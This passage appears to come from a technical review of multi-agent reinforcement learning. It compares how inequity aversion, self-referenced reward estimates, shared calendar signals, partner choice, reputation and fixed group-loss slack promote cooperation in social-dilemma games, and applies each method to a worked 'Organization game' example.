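Hughes and colleagues tested five agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river, which gives the cleaner no reward. In Harvest, apples regrow only if players leave nearby apples uneaten. In both games a player can fine another, which lowers the first player's reward by 1 and the second's by 50. Ordinary actor-critic learners failed to cooperate in either game.

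Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where groups of five guilty agents settled on two who cleaned regularly. Envy worked best in Harvest, where a single envious agent fined the others often enough to make them hold back, although the fines greatly reduced the group's reward. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the extra reward, its benefit disappeared. This suggests that the extra reward helps because the penalty comes at the time of the selfish act, long before the damage to the orchard appears.

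In the Organization game, the same formula runs into the role problem. Suppose Ana chooses self, Ben chooses balance, and Chloe and Dev choose group, earning 4, 2, 1 and 1. Chloe would gain 2 by switching to self. If the formula compares only this step's rewards, guilt stops her only if G is above 1.2 + 0.8A. Envy raises this threshold because, in a game without fines, switching is her only way to catch up. But once G is above 1, Ana does better by switching from self to balance, which lowers the total from 8 to 6. So no pair of weights keeps all four in their roles within one step. Comparing running totals would help if the employees took turns, because their pay would then even out.

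Inequity aversion changes the agents' goals and requires a lot of information. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see every other agent's running total of rewards at each step, whereas an employee sees only their own pay.

### Judging others' outcomes by one's own rewards

In October 2026, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose removed the need to see others' rewards in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. Each agent trains a model to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. It then applies this model to the other agents' observations and actions, which it can see during training, to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

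The agent can use these estimates in two ways. In *self-referenced reward*, it adds a social term such as inequity aversion to its own reward, which gives it a new goal. In *self-referenced advantage*, it keeps its reward the same and changes the policy update. It uses its own critic to estimate whether the others did better than expected, and if they did, it makes the action it took at that moment more likely. This has much the same effect as changing the reward, although the update no longer corresponds to any fixed objective.

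An optional *look-ahead* adds the critic's estimate of what the agent could expect to earn from the other's position. This matters in Clean Up, a version of Cleanup, because without it the agent that ate last looks much better off than the one cleaning the river, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat.

Mohamed and colleagues tested three games with eight training runs for each method. All agents used proximal policy optimisation, and the plain version had no social term.

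- In Escape Room, at least three of five agents must pay 1 to pull a lever before the others can collect 10 each at a door. Plain agents never learned to pull it. The best agents of both self-referenced kinds reached the optimum of 17, as did agents that saw true rewards.
- In Clean Up, benevolent agents that saw true rewards, and gained whenever the others did well, produced the most, about 1,530 apples. But two of the five did 96 percent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead produced about 12 percent less, and each did about a fifth of the cleaning and took about a fifth of the apples.
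- In Commons Harvest, agents must leave apples uneaten, as in Harvest. Self-referenced advantage doubled the plain agents' total, but benevolent agents with true rewards produced more still. Nearly all of the extra went to one agent.

In Clean Up, the inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards also beat those with true rewards. The agents with true rewards had no look-ahead in this comparison, so look-ahead may explain the gain better than the hidden rewards do. In Commons Harvest, the reward estimates were poor. The reward model relied on image features that the policy had learned for other purposes, and the penalty of 50 for being hit by a fine dominated what the model learned.

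Mohamed and colleagues then limited each agent's view to a window of 15 by 15 squares, so an agent had to judge others from places it might never have seen. Agents using self-referenced advantage with a benevolent term produced as much in Clean Up as before, and still several times as much as plain agents in Commons Harvest. Production collapsed for agents with inequity aversion in the reward. Their reward estimates were as accurate as with the full view, so the failure came from the look-ahead. It estimated each agent's prospects from a different part of the map, and agents reacted to gaps that did not exist. Adding the look-ahead to agents with true rewards also ruined their cooperation.

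Self-referenced advantage also weakens in larger groups, because it averages over everyone else, and each agent's action then counts for less.

The method can help even when agents value things differently. When two of the five agents in Clean Up valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, the self-referenced agents shared the returns more evenly than agents with true rewards, and their total return was similar. However, none of the agents let those who valued apples more eat more of them.

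In the Organization game, Ana would not need to model Ben's whole situation, because his reward depends only on his action and the group reward. A private report of his action therefore gives her an estimate of his reward. If she starts out thinking his three actions are equally likely and then gets a report that he chose group, she expects his individual reward to be 0.4, since the report might be wrong. If they both chose group, they earned the same reward, yet she estimates that he is 0.4 ahead. If she is envious, this gap created by noise lowers her own reward. Mohamed and colleagues give the general reason: comparing average estimates is not the same as averaging the comparisons.

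They also tried to share the lever's penalty more fairly by giving each agent a ledger of everyone's estimated returns across episodes, which reduces the value of further gains to an agent that has been ahead. The penalty did spread across the agents, but the group earned only about a quarter of the optimum because the agents had no information about whose turn it was to take it.

### A shared signal with no meaning

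Agents can settle whose turn it is with any signal they all see, even one that has nothing to do with the problem. Suppose Ana and Ben want exactly one of them to choose self. If they follow the same random rule, they succeed at most half the time. If they learn separately, they may end up in fixed roles, with one of them always in the worse role. But if both can see whether the month is odd or even, Ana can choose self in odd months and Ben in even ones.

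Learning separately, rather than the calendar, creates the difference between them, because it lets each agent attach its own actions to the same signal.

Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, tested this in a simulated fishery with up to 64 independent learners. Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, and the same effort catches more when there are more fish. Agents see only their own last effort and its reward, not the number of fish, the number of other agents or what the others do. Danassis and colleagues added one input, a number that counts from 1 up to a fixed limit and starts again.

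In a run with four agents and a signal with four possible values, two agents fished when the signal was 1 or 3, and the other two when it was 2 or 4. Without the signal, all four fished at every step at about 40 percent effort. In a run with two agents and a three-valued signal, the agents took turns on the first two values and both rested on the third, so the fish could recover.

In settings with 8 to 64 agents and fish ranging from very scarce to plentiful, the signal raised total reward by 258 percent on average. That average counts the scarcest settings, where the agents wiped out the fish with or without the signal, as no change. It also includes settings where only the agents without a signal wiped out the fish, so even a modest catch with the signal counts as a very large percentage gain. When fish were plentiful, the gain fell below 10 percent and the agents learned more slowly with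 the signal than without it. The signal's length didn't have to match the number of agents. With 32 agents, a signal of 16 values raised total reward by 263 percent on average, and one of 48 values raised it by 474 percent, possibly because the longer signal left more room for rest periods.

The result also depends on the learning method. When Danassis and colleagues used a different algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient, they found no sustainable policy in any setting, with or without the signal.

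Agents can use the signal without exchanging messages or knowing each other's rewards or actions, and it doesn't change their goals. In the Organization game, a four-month signal could keep all four employees at the same place in a rota of roles, which they would follow whenever there are several orders.

A calendar signal settles who does what, but it doesn't remove the temptation to choose self in a month assigned to group, so the employees still need a reason to follow the rota.

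### Choosing partners

One such reason is the risk of losing good partners. In several earlier studies, independent learners came to cooperate when they could choose whom to play with, but each agent could see every potential partner's last action. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (AAAI 2026), Leung, Turrini and colleagues asked whether agents could learn to cooperate using only their own experience.

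In the main experiments, 30 agents play a prisoner's dilemma over many rounds. In each round, every agent picks a partner, who can't refuse. An agent remembers only the last action each of the others took against it. It uses this memory to pick partners and to decide whether to cooperate with them.

With direct experience alone, fewer than 20 percent of games ended in mutual cooperation when only the agent that chose the partner learned from the choice. When both agents learned from it, the figure rose above 40 percent, but the most common outcome was still one agent exploiting the other.

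Leung and colleagues then let one randomly chosen agent watch each game and remember what both players did. After about 17,000 episodes, more than 90 percent of games ended in mutual cooperation. With 50 agents, about 85 percent did, and adding a second observer raised the share back above 90 percent.

The observers also led agents to play with more partners. An agent picked 4.26 different partners per episode on average with observers, but only 1.5 without them, because it then knew little about other agents. This left it vulnerable if a familiar partner started to defect. Most agents learned tit-for-tat, which made defecting unprofitable, and defectors gradually switched to cooperating. More exploration sped up learning but kept mutual cooperation below 80 percent, because more agents became unconditional cooperators, whom defectors could exploit.

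Partner choice leaves the agents' goals unchanged. It requires agents to recognise one another and accurately remember what each did. Leung and colleagues added no errors to what the agents saw, but reports in the Organization game are wrong one time in five, and false reports disrupt rules like tit-for-tat.

The employees also can't choose whom to work with, since the company's health depends on the whole staff. In the open version, the manager can fire people, but firing always removes the most recent hire, so the manager can't single out those who choose self.

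### Reputation when the stakes are uncertain

In these experiments, the payoffs stay the same. But an employee who can't see the company's health doesn't know how much the group action is currently worth. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) studies learners in a similar position.

Two agents drawn from a pool of ten each have 4 coins and either invest them or keep them. The game multiplies the invested coins by a factor f and splits the result equally between the two. An agent that invests gets back 2f coins from its own investment, so investing increases its own earnings only if f is above 2, but increases the pair's total if f is above 1. At f = 1.5, for example, each agent earns 6 if both invest and 4 if neither does, but an agent that keeps its coins while the other invests earns 7.

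In training, f ranged from 0.5 to 3.5. Under uncertainty, each agent saw f with a random error whose standard deviation was 2, which is large for that range. Orzan and colleagues tried two remedies, separately and together. The first gave each agent a good or bad *reputation* that the other could see. Agents earned a good one by investing with partners in good standing and refusing to invest with partners in bad standing. The second was an *intrinsic reward* equal to the payoff an agent would earn by playing against a copy of itself. This made up 90 percent of the agent's total reward.

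The table shows the share of choices that were cooperative. The last column is a calculated benchmark, the rate for a selfish agent that makes the best use of each noisy reading on its own by investing whenever the reading is above 2.

| True f | No uncertainty | Uncertainty | With reputation | With intrinsic reward | With both | Best selfish use of the readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
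| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

At f = 3.5, investing is best for everyone, yet uncertainty cut cooperation from 0.98 to 0.40. The readings are so poor that even an agent that used them perfectly would invest only 77 percent of the time. The rest of the drop came from a failure to learn, and the intrinsic reward reversed nearly all of that part. At f = 1.5, a selfish agent that knew f would never invest, yet cooperation without uncertainty was 0.78. Orzan and colleagues suggest that this came partly from training on many games in which investing was the right choice.

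The remedies also raised cooperation where it does harm. At f = 0.5, two agents that both invest earn 2 each, instead of the 4 each they would earn if neither invested, yet with the intrinsic reward they invested 31 percent of the time. When an agent plays against a copy of itself, both usually make the same choice, so investing looks good whenever f seems to be above 1, and the errors often make f seem that high.

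Orzan and colleagues also added agents that always followed the reputation rule. When these made up 90 percent of the pool, cooperation reached 0.98 at f = 1.5 and 1.00 at f = 3.5, but also 0.45 at f = 0.5.

A reputation gives an agent something new to observe without changing its own rewards, while an intrinsic reward changes the agent's goal but can be computed without learning anything about the others. Reputations require a record of what each agent did and the true value of f, because the rule leaves reputations unchanged when f is below 1. Nobody in the Organization game has that information. Employees could average their readings over time, which the agents in this experiment could not do, but health changes in the meantime.

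### Fixing how much the group may lose

With all these remedies, the balance between individual and group reward emerges from learning. Wray, Kumar and Zilberstein (2018), in *Integrated cooperation and competition in multi-agent decision-making*, let a designer set it directly. Their cooperative-competitive process has a group reward and a separate reward for each agent. In the version that puts the group first, the solution has two stages:

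1. Find V₀*, the highest total group reward that any joint policy can achieve, and keep every joint policy π with V₀* − V₀(π) ≤ δ.
2. Among these policies, find one from which no agent can raise its own reward by changing its policy alone while staying within the limit.

The model is a Dec-POMDP when the slack δ is zero and all agents have the same reward, and an ordinary POSG when the slack is unlimited. A second version puts individual rewards first and gives each agent its own slack.

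Wray and colleagues tested the group-first version with two robots on a grid of four squares. The robots earned a group reward for staying close together, and each could also push a box for its own reward. In one variant, the boxes formed a prisoner's dilemma. With no slack to pursue their own interests, the robots met and left the boxes alone. With a lot of slack, both pushed their boxes, which lowered the group reward and, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, their individual rewards too.

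In both variants, one robot usually did better than the other, although their starting positions were symmetric. Which one did better depended largely on the order in which the algorithm improved their policies.

The Organization game shows why. Suppose four employees with the illustrative payoffs all choose group at medium health, and the slack is zero. The group reward is 1 unless self choices outnumber group choices. Ana improves her policy first by switching to self, which raises her own reward from 1 to 4 and leaves the group reward at 1. Ben then does the same. Chloe can't follow, because a third self choice would eliminate the group reward. Ana and Ben now receive 4 a step, and Chloe and Dev receive 1. If Chloe and Dev had gone first, they would have received the higher reward. Wray and colleagues leave a fairer division of the slack to future work.

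The slack also limits only the discounted total, so it doesn't determine when the group loses. With γ = 0.9 and the penalty for very low health left out, a slack of 1 allows either a single self outcome in the first step or 22 good steps followed by self outcomes forever.

To fit the model to their game, He and colleagues had to add the bonus and separate public from private observations. Without these additions, their version reduces to the original.

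A slack leaves each agent's reward unchanged, but it changes the goal by limiting how the agent may pursue that reward. It also needs more information than any other remedy here. The planner has to know all the rules and rewards and compute the policies centrally, though the agents can then act on their own observations. Computing the policies took about three hours even for two robots on four squares, when each robot had six memory states. The algorithm is guaranteed to converge only in potential games, and the Organization game may not be one.
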